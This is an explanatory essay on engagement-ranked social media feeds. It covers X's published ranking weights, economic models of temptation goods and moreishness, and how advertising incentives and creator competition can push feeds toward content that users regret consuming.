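# Temptation goods and engagement-driven feeds: telling what users like from what they compulsively consume

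## How feeds read behaviour, and what makes something a temptation good

Social media and video platforms such as X, TikTok, YouTube and Instagram now use software to choose posts and order them for each user, instead of simply showing them in the order people publish them. The software estimates what each user would like to see, mostly from engagement signals, which are recorded behaviours such as a click, a like, a reply or a second of watch time. Engagement-based ranking orders the feed by how much of this behaviour the platform's models predict for each item.

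People also engage with things they do not value. They click on things they would rather have skipped, and they stay up later than they meant to. Economists call something a "temptation good" if people enjoy consuming it but, looking ahead, do not want to consume it. A platform that counts every click as a sign of preference can end up supplying more and more temptation goods while its staff believe they are serving users better.

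### How a feed turns behaviour into a ranking

X is the best-documented case, because the company has published much of its code, first in 2023 (when it was still Twitter) and then in a rebuilt version from January 2026. In the documentation for the newer code, X (2026) describes the steps that follow when a user opens the "For You" feed. The system first gathers candidates: recent posts from accounts the user follows, and posts by strangers that a retrieval model finds by matching a numerical profile of the user against profiles of the posts. In the older system this pool held some 1,700 posts, according to Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*. Filters drop duplicates, old posts and posts from blocked accounts. A neural network then takes the user's engagement history and estimates, for every remaining candidate, the probability that this user will like it, reply to it,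 repost it, click on it, linger over it, report it, and so on. A final component multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

score = Σ (weight of action × predicted probability of action)

The system sorts the candidates by score and shows those at the top, after some adjustments and a last check for spam and violent material.

Li and Gao (2026) point out in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* that the probabilities in the sum are forecasts of what users will do, whereas the weights express the platform's judgement of how much each reaction is worth. X published its working weights on 13 August 2026. Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, gives them as 0.5 for liking a post, 5 for replying, 0.4 for clicking on it, 20 for copying its link, −43.2 for pressing "not interested" and −234 for reporting it.

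Suppose either of two posts could go at the top of a cyclist's feed. One is a guide to repairing a gear cable, from an account the cyclist follows. In the other, a stranger picks a quarrel about cyclists. The weights below are X's, but the probabilities are invented.

| Action | Weight | Guide: probability | Guide: points | Quarrel: probability | Quarrel: points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 10% | 0.050 | 4% | 0.020 |
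| Reply | 5 | 1% | 0.050 | 6% | 0.300 |
| Click | 0.4 | 5% | 0.020 | 20% | 0.080 |
| Copy link | 20 | 0.4% | 0.080 | 0.1% | 0.020 |
| "Not interested" | −43.2 | 0.1% | −0.043 | 0.4% | −0.173 |
| Score | | | 0.157 | | 0.247 |

The quarrel ranks above the guide because of replies, although the cyclist is more likely to like the guide and four times as likely to share its link. X also multiplies the scores of posts from accounts the user doesn't follow by 0.75, which lowers the quarrel's score to 0.185, still above the guide's. But if the predicted chance that the cyclist would press "not interested" on the quarrel rose from 0.4 to 0.5 per cent, the guide would rank first. Negative feedback therefore has a large effect in this formula, provided that users press the button or resemble people who do.

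The weights apply to probabilities, not counts, so one actual report does not cancel 468 likes. Some readers of the code concluded that it does, and X added a note the next day to correct them. Reports are on average more than a thousand times rarer than likes, so a small weight on them would have no effect on the ranking. The weights also change often. In 2023 a reply counted 27 times as much as a like (13.5 points), and by August 2026 it counted ten times as much. By early December the weight on a like had risen to 0.708 and the "not interested" penalty to −55.72, according to one user's reading of the releases (Mick, *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*).

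The 2023 formula did not count dwell time, the seconds a user spends on a post while scrolling, but the newer one does. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan welcomed the omission, arguing that ranking by such passive behaviour amplifies trashy content that people cannot help staring at, even if they would never share it. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's AI-assisted reading of the August 2026 code, reports a weight of 0.004 for each predicted second. Ten predicted seconds would then add 0.04 points, nearly as much as the repair guide gets from its likes, though the actual contribution depends on how the model scales its output.

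Outsiders can check this arithmetic, but not everything it depends on. In the older repository, Bekavac and Mayer found 13 places where the running code relies on a model, service, label list or setting that X had not released. Kumari reported in *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered* that the August 2026 release filled in many values, but that X withheld the systems that use its language model Grok to predict rule violations.

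In the last step, the model learns from the user's response. If the cyclist replies to the quarrel, the reply enters the engagement history, and the model will predict more replies to similar posts. Lerman (2026), in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, describes a loop in which behaviour becomes data, the data train the algorithm, and the algorithm selects what people see and can react to next. Lerman argues that the loop favours impulse, because fast emotional reactions are more frequent and more uniform across people than considered ones, and so easier to predict. This is a theoretical argument, not a measurement, but such a bias could arise without anyone at the platform choosing it.

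A platform could try to correct for impulse by giving more weight to reactions that take effort. Li and Gao sort likes and reposts into a fast class, and replies and quotations into a slow one. They show that a weighted sum lets one class substitute for the other at a fixed rate, so the score discards information about the mix. At the August weights, ten percentage points of like probability add as much to the score as one point of reply probability. Among election tweets with equal total engagement, replies made up an average of 33.0% of replies, reposts and quotations for tweets linking to low-credibility sources, and 46.4% for tweets linking to high-credibility sources. But effort is a poor test of endorsement. The quarrel in the example wins because of its replies, and people can regret an angry reply that took them five minutes to write.

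### Revealed preference and the bowl of crisps

The weighted sum serves users only if their behaviour is a fair guide to what they want. Economists call this assumption revealed preference. Paul Samuelson introduced it in 1938 as a way to study consumers through their purchases, without making any claim about their thoughts or feelings.

Platforms have clear reasons to assume that behaviour shows what users want. Every session produces data on every user at almost no extra cost, whereas a survey interrupts people and reaches only those who answer. Behaviour is also more credible than talk in one way, because users spend their own time on what they choose. And a company that relies on the assumption doesn't have to decide what is good for people. The assumption often works well. In a conference poster on *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan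 acknowledge that the most viewed calculus tutorial may be the best one.

As a counter-example, the full paper, *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022), describes a party guest who empties a bowl of crisps almost without noticing. The host infers that the guest loves crisps and refills the bowl. The guest finishes that one too and goes home wishing there had been fewer crisps and the host had been less attentive. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it would probably have been kind. The empty bowl looks the same either way, so a host who watches only the bowl cannot tell the two cases apart.

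The host in this story means well and earns nothing from the crisps. The host's mistake is to read behaviour as preference, which is a different problem from the more familiar complaint that platforms sacrifice their users' interests for advertising revenue. A platform could make the same mistake even if it gave up advertising altogether. It could also make it on a much larger scale, because a host can't redesign the crisps for each guest, while a feed selects from an immense stock of content and its operators can tune the selection until consumption stops rising.

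The host needs a way to tell which foods cause trouble, so as to rely less on the empty bowl when judging those foods. Kleinberg and colleagues do not conclude that the host should ban crisps, since some crisps are part of a good party.

### The definition of a temptation good

The term comes from development economics. In *The Shape of Temptation* (2010), Abhijit Banerjee and Sendhil Mullainathan set out to explain why poor households save and borrow as they do. They define temptation goods as goods that give positive utility to the self that consumes them, but none to any earlier self that anticipates the consumption. In a two-period version, let *x* stand for ordinary goods and *z* for temptation goods. The person today maximises

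u(x₁) + v(z₁) + δu(x₂)

where *u* and *v* measure the enjoyment of each kind of good and δ discounts the future. Today's temptations count, and tomorrow's ordinary goods count, but the term v(z₂) is missing. When tomorrow comes, the person will enjoy *z* after all and will spend on it. Today's self foresees this and treats it like a tax: whatever part of the money saved goes on temptations is, from today's point of view, lost.

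The same reasoning applies to time. Someone who expects to lose a third of tomorrow evening to short videos will value only the other two thirds, and so has less reason to keep the evening free.

The definition of a temptation good is narrower than the everyday idea of "junk" content. The person must enjoy the good while consuming it, so a video watched without enjoyment does not qualify. The quality of the good does not matter. A silly series that a viewer looks forward to all week is not a temptation good for that viewer, because they also wanted to watch it beforehand. A temptation good is one that a person wants at the time but did not want earlier, and a record of clicks shows only what they chose at the time.

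### When a tempting option costs something even if nobody takes it

Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer proposed a different account in *Temptation and Self-Control* (2001). Their person first chooses a menu and later picks an item from it. In standard theory an extra option can never make a menu worse, because one can always ignore it. Gul and Pesendorfer drop that principle and value a menu *A* as

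U(A) = max [u(x) + v(x)] − max v(y)

where *x* and *y* each range over everything on the menu. Here *u* is the person's ranking when committing in advance, and *v* is the pull of each item at the moment of choice. (The *v* of Banerjee and Mullainathan measured enjoyment.) The person picks the item with the highest sum of the two, and the pull of the most tempting item available counts as a loss, which the pull of the item actually picked offsets.

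A person can spend the evening reading a novel (u = 10, v = 1) or watching a video feed (u = 4, v = 5). The evening is worth 10 + 1 − 1 = 10 if only the novel is available and 4 + 5 − 5 = 4 if only the feed is. When both are available, the novel has the higher sum, 11 against 9, so the person reads, but the evening is worth only 11 − 5 = 6. Resisting the feed lowers the evening's value by 4 units, and the reader would give up as much as 4 units to have left the phone in another room. If the feed's pull (v) rises from 5 to 9, its sum becomes 13, the person gives in and watches, and the evening is worth 13 − 9 = 4, the same as with only the feed.

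When a person resists the feed and reads the novel, the platform's log shows no session that evening, just as it would for someone indifferent to the feed. The loss to the person who resists becomes visible only if they can choose in advance which options they will have, for instance by deleting an app or setting a time limit that is hard to undo. Economists call such self-imposed limits commitment devices. Even these are imperfect evidence, since people may also delete an app to save storage or to avoid having to decide.

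### Present bias, habit, addiction and "wanting"

People often confuse temptation with four related ideas. Kleinberg and colleagues deliberately leave out the specific mechanisms and use two "selves", an impulsive system 1 and a forward-looking system 2. That is reasonable for a general model, but the mechanisms affect behaviour differently and need different remedies.

Present bias is a distortion in how people weigh time. In the version that David Laibson (1997) and Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin (1999) made standard, a person multiplies the value of everything in the future by a factor β below one. Suppose β is 0.5, and one more hour of videos brings 6 units of pleasure tonight and 8 units of tiredness tomorrow. A day ahead, both are in the future, so the hour is worth 0.5 × (6 − 8) = −1 and the person doesn't want it. At the moment of choice, only the tiredness is in the future, so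 the hour is worth 6 − 0.5 × 8 = 2 and the person watches. Present bias affects every choice whose benefits and harms arrive at different times, including overspending and putting off the dentist. A temptation good is a particular thing that the earlier self does not want, and someone with no general impatience can still be tempted by one.

People can act out of habit without enjoying what they do or feeling conflicted about it. Psychologists define a habit as a response that repetition has tied to a cue, so that the cue triggers it even when the reward is gone. David Neal, Wendy Wood and colleagues tested this with popcorn in *The Pull of the Past* (2011). In a cinema, people with a strong popcorn habit ate about as much stale popcorn as fresh. In a meeting room, without the usual cue, they ate less of the stale popcorn. A commuter who opens an app at every bus stop may also be acting out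 of habit. People are glad to have some habits, so automatic use alone doesn't prove harm.

Addiction is the strongest of the four terms, and the one that people who write about social media use most loosely. Clinicians look for impaired control and for use that continues despite serious harm. Economists use the word differently. In *A Theory of Rational Addiction* (1988), Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy call a good addictive when past consumption raises the desire for more, and they show that a person with consistent preferences could knowingly develop such a pattern. Addiction in their sense involves no temptation. Conversely, most temptation goods, such as crisps, do not cause anything a clinician would recognise as addiction.

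The distinction between "wanting" and "liking" comes from neuroscience. Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson argued in a 1998 review that the brain produces a reward's pull and its pleasure through partly separate systems. Rats that had lost nearly all the dopamine in the relevant brain regions no longer sought food and would have starved without help, yet they still made the normal facial expressions of pleasure when researchers put sugar in their mouths. In later experiments, animals with raised dopamine worked harder for a reward but did not appear to enjoy it more. Berridge and Robinson put "wanting" in quotation marks because they mean this cue-driven pull rather than a considered wish.

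If something similar happens in a feed, users could keep scrolling through material they barely enjoy, and watch time would reflect their urge to continue rather than their enjoyment. Such material would not strictly be a temptation good, because a temptation good has to please people while they consume it. The rat experiments cannot establish how much scrolling is of this kind. Liking something also doesn't show that a person wants it on reflection, since people can thoroughly enjoy an hour they had hoped to spend asleep. People disagree about whether the reflective view should prevail in such cases.

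Under each of these ideas, how an item is classed depends on the person and the time. Kleinberg and colleagues remark in a footnote that some people have trouble resisting nuts and others do not. The guide to gear cables enriches a cyclist with a broken bicycle, in the sense that it leaves something of lasting value. The same guide may tempt a student who has an exam in the morning and is on the sixth repair video of the night, and it may stop tempting that student once the exam is over. A platform would therefore have to judge each item for a given person at a given time, rather than label its catalogue once. But the signals it has most of, clicks and watch time, may look the same for the cyclist and the student.

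## A model in which longer sessions can leave users worse off

Kleinberg and colleagues turned the story of the host and the crisps into a mathematical model to find out when session length is a good guide to what the user gained. In the model, the platform is the well-meaning host, and it observes only how long users stay.

### The two phases of a session

The user scrolls through a stream of items, one at a time. As long as the reflective self is interested, each item gives it an average value of v. For each item, the user also gives up W, the outside option, which is the value of spending the same time elsewhere. After each item, the reflective self stays interested with probability q, the span of the content. Otherwise it loses interest, and later items give it no value.

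The impulsive self reacts faster. An item appeals to it with probability p, called the content's moreishness, and when that happens the user moves on to the next item without considering whether to leave. The reflective self decides whether to stay only when an item doesn't appeal to the impulsive self. The reflective self also decides whether to open the app, taking into account the part of the visit it won't control.

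A session therefore starts with a wanted phase. This always includes one item, includes a second with probability q, a third with probability q², and so on. Its expected length is 1 + q + q² + …, which equals 1/(1 − q), and each item leaves the user better off by v − W. Then comes an overrun, in which the reflective self would like to leave but the user carries on until an item fails to appeal to the impulsive self. The overrun includes at least one item with probability p and at least two with probability p², so it lasts p/(1 − p) items on average. Each of them costs W and brings nothing. Adding the two phases gives:

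expected utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

If the expected utility would be negative, the user does not open the app, and both quantities are zero.

Suppose that W = 1, v = 2 and q = 0.9, and that only the moreishness varies.

| Moreishness p | Wanted items | Overrun items | Session length | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
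| 0.8 | 10 | 4 | 14 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 9 | 19 | 1 |
| 10/11 (about 0.909) | 10 | 10 | 20 | 0 |
| Above 10/11 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The user wants ten items in every case. Each extra item the user consumes because of moreishness lowers utility by one unit. If the loss from the extra items exceeds the gain from the ten wanted ones, the user stays away.

### Why the platform sees success until the user leaves

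The longest sessions in the table occur where the user gains nothing from a visit. The same would be true with other numbers, because as long as the user gains something, the platform can raise p slightly and the user will still visit, and for longer. If G is the gain from the wanted phase, (v − W)/(1 − q), session length peaks at p = G/(G + W), which is 10/11 here.

Suppose the platform's engineers raise p by 0.01 at a time and track the average session length. Up to 0.90, each increase lengthens the average session by more than the last, and going from 0.89 to 0.90 adds almost a whole item. At 0.91, the average falls to zero. Kleinberg and colleagues compare this to going "cold turkey" and remark that people who announce they are deleting an account are often the heaviest users. They offer no data for this, but their model explains how heavy use and quitting could go together.

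The sudden exit depends partly on how the model treats boredom. In an alternative version, each item is worth a fixed fraction of the one before, and the reflective self plans to stop after a certain number. With v = 2, W = 1 and each item worth a tenth less than the last, raising p from 0.3 to 0.4 shortens the expected session from 7.4 items to 6.7, because the user plans to stop one item sooner to allow for the overrun. As p rises, session length repeatedly climbs and then drops slightly. A varied population would also make the exit less sudden. People with better things to do would leave earlier, so the platform would see longer sessions among a shrinking group of users, and it could get some warning by counting return visits.

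### The content manifold

A platform's staff can choose features of the content, such as topic, format or source, but they cannot set p directly. Each choice brings some combination of moreishness, span and value that they cannot observe. Kleinberg and colleagues call the set of combinations the platform can reach the "content manifold". One simple way to change the combination is to mix sources. A feed that draws at random from several sources has the weighted average of their p, q and v, so a feed of half sports highlights and half science videos lies midway between the two.

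Whether longer sessions mean users are better off depends on how the platform changes the feed. The three changes below start from the feed with p = 0, q = 0.9 and v = 2, where sessions last 10 items and are worth 10 units.

If quality rises, span and value increase together while moreishness stays at zero. At q = 0.95 and v = 2.05, sessions last 20 items and are worth 21 units. If only moreishness rises, sessions can also reach 20 items, but at that length they are worth nothing. An experiment in which average session length doubled would therefore be consistent with a rise in either quality or moreishness.

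If moreishness and value rise together, utility increases with engagement up to a point. Let v equal 2 + p, so that items with higher p are also somewhat better. As p rises from 0, utility climbs from 10 to a peak of about 14.7 at p = 0.68, where sessions last 12.2 items. It then falls, reaching zero at p = 0.95, where sessions last 29.5 items. (Utility rises at first only if value grows quickly enough with moreishness, which in this example means by more than 0.1 for each unit of p.) Eliminating moreishness would also serve the user poorly here, since the user is better off at the peak, with two unwanted items, than at p = 0 with none.

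The model doesn't determine which of these directions a real platform will take. The feedback loop that Lerman describes would push it towards moreishness.

These examples prove that session length alone cannot establish whether a change helped users. Collecting more of the same data wouldn't help, because swapping p and q leaves the whole distribution of session lengths unchanged, not just the average. With v = 6 and W = 1, for example, a feed with q = 0.9 and p = 0.5 is worth 49 units per visit, while a feed with q = 0.5 and p = 0.9 is worth 1. The proof cannot show that any real feed resembles the worse one. Showing that would require measuring moreishness, span and value on working platforms, which Kleinberg and colleagues did not do.

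### When engagement misleads, and when it is nearly right

Whenever the content that produces the longest sessions differs from the content that serves users best, it is more moreish, or it has a longer span and a lower value, or both.

Content with a longer span but a lower value can mislead a platform even when users have no impulsive self. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of someone looking for a tutorial. Suppose one clear video is worth 5 units and finishes the job. With W = 1, the session lasts one item and leaves the user 4 units better off. A series of confusing videos, each worth 1.5 units, with q = 0.8, takes five items on average and leaves the user only 2.5 units better off. A platform that maximises session length will choose the series. The user makes a sensible decision at every step, because each further video is worth more than the time it takes. None of these videos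 is a temptation good, so tools for self-control would not help the user, but a clearer video would.

Kleinberg and colleagues also show when engagement is a safe target. If no content on offer has a moreishness above a, and all of it has a value within b of some level v₀, then maximising engagement costs the user at most

2bT + a(v₀ + b)/(1 − a)

where T is the expected session length under the content that is best for the user. With a = 0.1, b = 0.05, v₀ = 2 and T = 10, the loss is at most 1.2 units out of roughly 10. With a = 0.8 it could be as much as 9.2, so the guarantee is worth very little. A library of plain reference material might meet the conditions. A general video feed, which mixes content of very different value, probably does not.

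A platform could learn more from surveys, but only if its analysts compare versions of the feed rather than sessions on the same version. In the model, a very long session is probably long because of whichever phase tends to last longer. When q is greater than p, long sessions are therefore mostly wanted, and users who happen to have a long session are better off than those who have a short one. In the main example with p = 0.8, a session of 10 items is worth 2.9 units on average and a session of 30 items is worth 15.8. Users would report more satisfaction after longer sessions, even though raising p from 0 to 0.8 lengthened the average session and cut average utility from 10 to 6. An analyst who compared only sessions on the same version might wrongly conclude that longer is better.

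### Autoplay, breaks and the number of recommendations

The model represents design choices as changes to the same three parameters. Autoplay raises p, because the next item starts before the reflective self can step in. The model therefore implies that switching autoplay off will shorten sessions, especially where content is moreish. If autoplay adds far more viewing of celebrity gossip than of science videos, that is some evidence that people watch the gossip more on impulse. Videos embedded in other sites are a related case, since users come across them without deciding to open the app.

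*An Experimental Study Of Netflix Use and the Effects of Autoplay* (2024) tested how autoplay affects viewing time among 76 regular Netflix users in the United States. Half of them switched autoplay off for 10 to 17 days. Compared with the control group, and adjusting for each group's viewing over the previous six months, they watched 21 minutes less a day and their sessions were about 17 minutes shorter. Daily viewing rose in both groups, perhaps because people knew that researchers would see their history, but it rose less without autoplay.

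The shorter sessions are consistent with the model, but the experiment measured minutes rather than utility. Having to press a button for each episode may stop people from watching episodes they wanted as well as ones they didn't. Participants' own views were mixed. Before the study, 95% said they felt in control of how long they spent on Netflix, but 62% said they did not like content to play automatically.

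A break reminder works in the opposite direction. Kleinberg and colleagues treat it as an item with low moreishness, low value and high span. Suppose one item in ten, on average, is a break, with p = 0, v = 0 and q = 1. In the feed with p = 0.9, averaging in the breaks shortens the session from 19 items to 15.4, breaks included, and raises utility from 1 to 4.6. In a feed with p = 0.1, the same breaks lower utility from 9.9 to 8.8, because they interrupt people who were mostly watching what they wanted. So a platform can't judge a break feature without knowing the content around it. If many users leave as soon as a break appears, the content before it was probably moreish.

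Some platforms let users pick the next item from several recommendations. Kleinberg and colleagues extend the model to this case by assuming that the user scans the options in random order and takes the first one that appeals to the impulsive self. If none does, the reflective self picks the best option or leaves. A longer list improves the best option available to the reflective self, but makes it less likely that the reflective self gets to choose. If each option has a 10% chance of triggering an impulsive choice, the chance that at least one will is 41% with five options and 65% with ten.

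For this reason the number of options that maximises engagement tends to be higher than the number that is best for users, but it can also be lower. In one example, a user wants exactly one item, each item is equally likely to be worth 1.011 or 1.05, and the outside option is worth 1. The user accepts any item if the platform offers only one, but if it offers two, the user waits for an item worth 1.05 and leaves if neither is. The second option gives the user slightly more utility but cuts average consumption from 1.01 items to 0.77, so a platform that maximised engagement would offer too little choice.

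### How far the assumptions hold

The model treats items as independent draws, so their order makes no difference, though some evidence suggests that it does in practice. In *WatchLens*, Kim and Lee (2026) had 30 students watch short videos from a pool of 1,000 on a purpose-built site. The site recommended other videos next to each one, either from the same category or from all five, and each student used each version for two days. Median watch time per session was 700 seconds with the varied recommendations and 1,079 seconds with the similar ones. The test is imperfect because the students had to use the site for at least 20 minutes a day. Also, anyone who clicked on a favourite category then received more of it, so the similar recommendations may simply have suited people's tastes better.

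Experiments by Kaitlin Woolley and Marissa Sharif raise the same doubt about span. The American Marketing Association (2023) reports their finding that consuming similar media in a row can increase people's preference for more of it, apparently because the category comes to mind more easily and people then expect to enjoy it more. Woolley told Fleischman (2021) that people in the studies wanted to keep watching, although one would expect viewers to have had enough after a video or two on a topic. In the model, the reflective self's interest can only run out. If the pull of a feed grows during a session, the formula above understates how long sessions last. The effect on welfare is less clear, since wanting to keep watching could reflect greater moreishness or a longer span, and these have opposite effects on utility.

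The assumption that users forecast accurately matters more. They don't need to know p, q and v separately, but they do need to know what a visit will be worth on average, because nothing else in the model stops their utility from falling below zero. Take a user who believes that p is 0.8 when it is really 0.95. The user expects a gain of 6 units, opens the app, stays for 29 items and ends up 9 units worse off. As long as the mistake lasts, the user keeps coming back, and the platform never sees the collapse that would have alerted it. Overconfident users could therefore fare much worse than the model allows. Finding out how common such users are would take experiments on self-control.

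Kleinberg and colleagues also hold the content fixed during a session, so the feed does not respond to what the user does. In *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025), it does. The reflective self decides whether to engage with each recommendation, and the impulsive self determines for how long. The algorithm learns from refusals, but a user who refuses a tempting item loses whatever it was worth. Where other users' behaviour strongly favours tempting content, refusing is worthwhile only for users who look far enough ahead. If the item they really want is worth 5 units and the tempting one 4, they must care about more than five future interactions. If the tempting one is worth 4.5, they must care about more than ten. Users with shorter horizons engage with the tempting items, and the algorithm keeps recommending such items to them.

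A button that takes a little effort to press, like X's "not interested", makes steering easier because it lets users object to an item without giving it up. If the tempting item holds people twice as long as the other and pressing the button takes half a unit of effort, the threshold falls from 5 interactions to 3.5. Shirali assumes that users know what each item is worth to them and that the algorithm has complete information about their strategies, so steering a real feed is probably harder.

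Tastes are fixed in both models. Kleinberg and colleagues distinguish moreishness from addiction because, in their model, scrolling tonight doesn't affect how hard the feed is to resist tomorrow. They suggest adding habit formation in later work. If each evening raised p slightly, a feed worth 6 units today could become worthless within months.

Kleinberg and colleagues also make the moral assumption that the reflective self's preferences are the person's true ones, so their model gives no weight to any pleasure the impulsive self takes in the overrun. Counting that pleasure at half a unit per item would raise the value of the 20-item session from 0 to 5. Someone who thinks enjoyment in the moment deserves some weight can accept the mathematics and still judge the moreish feed less harshly.

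The platform in this model means well, but sessions would be just as long, and worth just as little, if it lengthened them to sell advertising. *Engagement Maximization* (Hébert and Zhong, 2022) reaches a similar result from nearly opposite assumptions. Its users are fully rational, and its platform knows exactly what they want but cares only about holding their attention. In one example, a person has to choose between two actions that are equally likely to be right. The right one brings a gain of 1, the wrong one a loss of 1, and each unit of time spent waiting subtracts 2. If the person could design the information they receive, they would choose a signal that is right 73% of the time and arrives after 0.11 units of time on average, for a net gain of 0.24. A signal that is right 92% of the time but takes 0.40 units to arrive holds their attention almost four times as long and leaves a gain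 of only 0.02. The platform's best strategy reduces the gain to zero by sending mostly irrelevant items and, rarely, a very useful one.

If users said in a survey that they got nothing out of a feed, the cause could therefore be either impulse or a platform that rationed useful content, and the survey alone would not be enough to tell which. Hébert and Zhong's result depends, however, on the platform being free to choose any flow of information. If users can change their minds only gradually, so that no single item settles a question, then under some conditions the platform's interests coincide with the users' and users keep the whole gain.

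## Why platforms, creators and users do not correct the error by themselves

A host who keeps refilling a guest's bowl of crisps would stop on learning that the guest regretted eating them. A platform also has to earn money, and it depends on creators who compete for places in the feed. It might therefore keep showing users content even if it knew they regretted it. Users who tried to train the feed to show them better content would have to give something up.

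### Advertising pays for time, subscriptions for satisfaction

Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and Stalinski (2024), in *A Model of Harmful Yet Engaging Content on Social Media*, ask when a platform profits from content that makes its users worse off. In their model, a user who spends time *q* on a feed gets

net benefit = u(q, h) − w(1 + a)q

where *h* is the share of harmful content, *w* is what an hour is worth elsewhere and *a* is the amount of advertising that comes with each unit of content. The user chooses the *q* that makes the net benefit largest, and stays away if even that is not worth it.

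The result depends on the distinction between the value of the whole visit and the value of one more minute. Harmful content lowers the value of the visit but can raise the value of another minute, in which case economists call it a complement to time spent. Even a user with no impulsive self may wish they had never seen an abusive post and yet, having seen it, want to read the replies.

Suppose that on a clean feed the value of an extra hour starts at 3 units and falls by 1 unit for every hour already spent, and that an hour elsewhere is worth 1 unit. The time taken by ads is small enough to ignore. The user stays for 2 hours and gains 2 units compared with spending that time elsewhere. Now suppose that harmful posts add half a unit to the value of every hour but cause 2 units of distress however long the visit lasts. The user stays for 2.5 hours and gains 1.125 units.

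An advertising platform earns money from the total time users spend, so the harmful feed brings in 25% more from each user who remains. It is more profitable as long as fewer than a fifth of users leave and advertisers don't pay less to appear on it. A subscription platform can charge at most what the visit is worth to the user, which is 2 units for the clean feed and 1.125 for the harmful one. The platform earns nothing from the extra half hour, so it has no reason to show the harmful posts.

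Network effects can bring back the incentive to show harmful content. In an online appendix, Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues assume that users benefit from the time others spend on the platform, for instance because there is more to read. If harmful content keeps everyone there longer, it can make a subscription more valuable even though each user dislikes the content. In the example, the extra half hour that others spend would have to be worth more to the user than the 0.875 units the user loses, which is 1.75 units per hour. The incentive is strongest when the platform has many subscribers and few would cancel over a higher fee.

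The subscription result also assumes that people deciding whether to pay know how a feed affects them. Netflix sells subscriptions but still uses autoplay, perhaps because people who watch more are more likely to renew, whether or not they wanted to watch that much.

Some evidence supports the advertising half of the model. In *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025) recruited 742 people to install a browser extension. The extension hid toxic text on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube for a randomly chosen treatment group but not for the control group.

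The hiding lasted six weeks. Time on Facebook fell by 9%, or 1.3 minutes a day, and people saw 27% fewer ads there. In a separate survey experiment with 4,120 people, those who saw more toxic posts were 18% more likely to open the comments. They also seemed to want more money to read further hateful posts than to read neutral ones, but not to read profane ones. So toxic content can hold people's attention without pleasing them, but not all of it makes them worse off.

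Newspapers that sell both advertising and subscriptions can be used to test the subscription half. Yan and Miller (2026), in *Engagement vs. Commitment*, followed the registered readers of a major European paper for 40 weeks. When the supply of polarising articles rose, readers spent more time on the site but were no more likely to subscribe. Around a national election, each extra click on an article with hostile us-versus-them language lowered the chance of subscribing that week by about 1.6 percentage points. The average chance was only 0.63%, so a drop that large is impossible for a typical reader, and the size of the estimate should be treated with caution. Its direction still fits the model. Yan and Miller calculate that the paper lost at least 59 times as much subscription revenue from each such click as it earned in advertising.

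Most large social platforms rely on advertising. It made up about 97% of Meta's revenue in the last quarter of 2024, according to *Addictive Platform Design* (Banchio, Decarolis and colleagues, 2026). Such platforms still have some reason to remove extreme posts. *Social Media, Content Moderation, and Technology*, a 2021 model, implies that an advertising platform will do so if the moderate users this attracts outnumber the users it drives away. But Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues show that a platform can profit from removing some harmful posts and promoting others, since users may like to see rule-breakers punished. Visible moderation is therefore weak evidence that harmful content is no longer profitable.

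### What creators make for an engagement-ranked feed

So far the stock of content has been held fixed, but in practice creators respond to whatever the ranking rewards. *Clickbait vs. Quality* (Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier, 2024) models creators who can attract engagement either through quality, which users like but is expensive to produce, or through tricks such as sensational headlines, which are cheap to produce but users dislike. For video, quality could correspond to span and tricks to moreishness.

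In their simplest version, an item with quality *x* and trickery *y* has

engagement = x + y

value to the user = 1 + x − y

cost to the creator = x + gy

where *g*, a number below one, is the cost of trickery relative to quality. (The 1 is what an item is worth with no effort of either kind, and users here are all equally tolerant of tricks.) The platform recommends the item with the highest engagement, leaving out any that the user would refuse because its value is below zero. The creator of the recommended item earns 1.

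A creator with no quality to offer can raise trickery to 1 before users refuse the item. Beyond that, the creator has to add a unit of quality for every unit of trickery to keep users from leaving. Quality and trickery therefore rise together, and the best-made items also have the most lurid headlines. Competition raises quality, but creators cancel the benefit to users by adding more tricks.

The following figures come from solving this version for two creators.

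| Ranking rule | Relative cost of tricks (g) | Average quality of what users see | Average value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement | 0 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Engagement | 0.1 | 0.52 | 0.003 |
| Engagement | 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| Quality | Any | 0.67 | 1.67 |
| Random | Any | 0 | 1 |

Engagement ranking produces better-made content than random selection, but users would be better off with random selection, which gives creators no reason to work on quality or play tricks. Making tricks harder lowers quality, because creators put more of their resources into the tricks. Immorlica and colleagues infer that platforms could raise quality by publishing their ranking formulas, which would save creators the work of figuring out how to game them. In this example, however, making tricks easier leaves users slightly worse off, so the higher quality is a poor argument for publishing the formulas.

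Users can fare better when they differ in how much trickery they tolerate. To reach the less tolerant users, a creator has to use fewer tricks or improve quality, and the more tolerant users then get an item they value. Immorlica and colleagues construct cases with two such groups in which engagement ranking serves users better than random selection. This happens when the groups have fairly similar tolerance. If their tolerance differs widely, creators may aim at only one group.

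When users fall into many distinct groups, ranking by engagement can even produce less engagement than ranking by quality, because each creator competes for a small audience and invests little. A platform might not discover this from an ordinary experiment, because engagement ranking by definition gets the most engagement from a fixed stock of content, and the loss appears only after creators have adapted. The platform would also need to measure quality, which it cannot observe directly.

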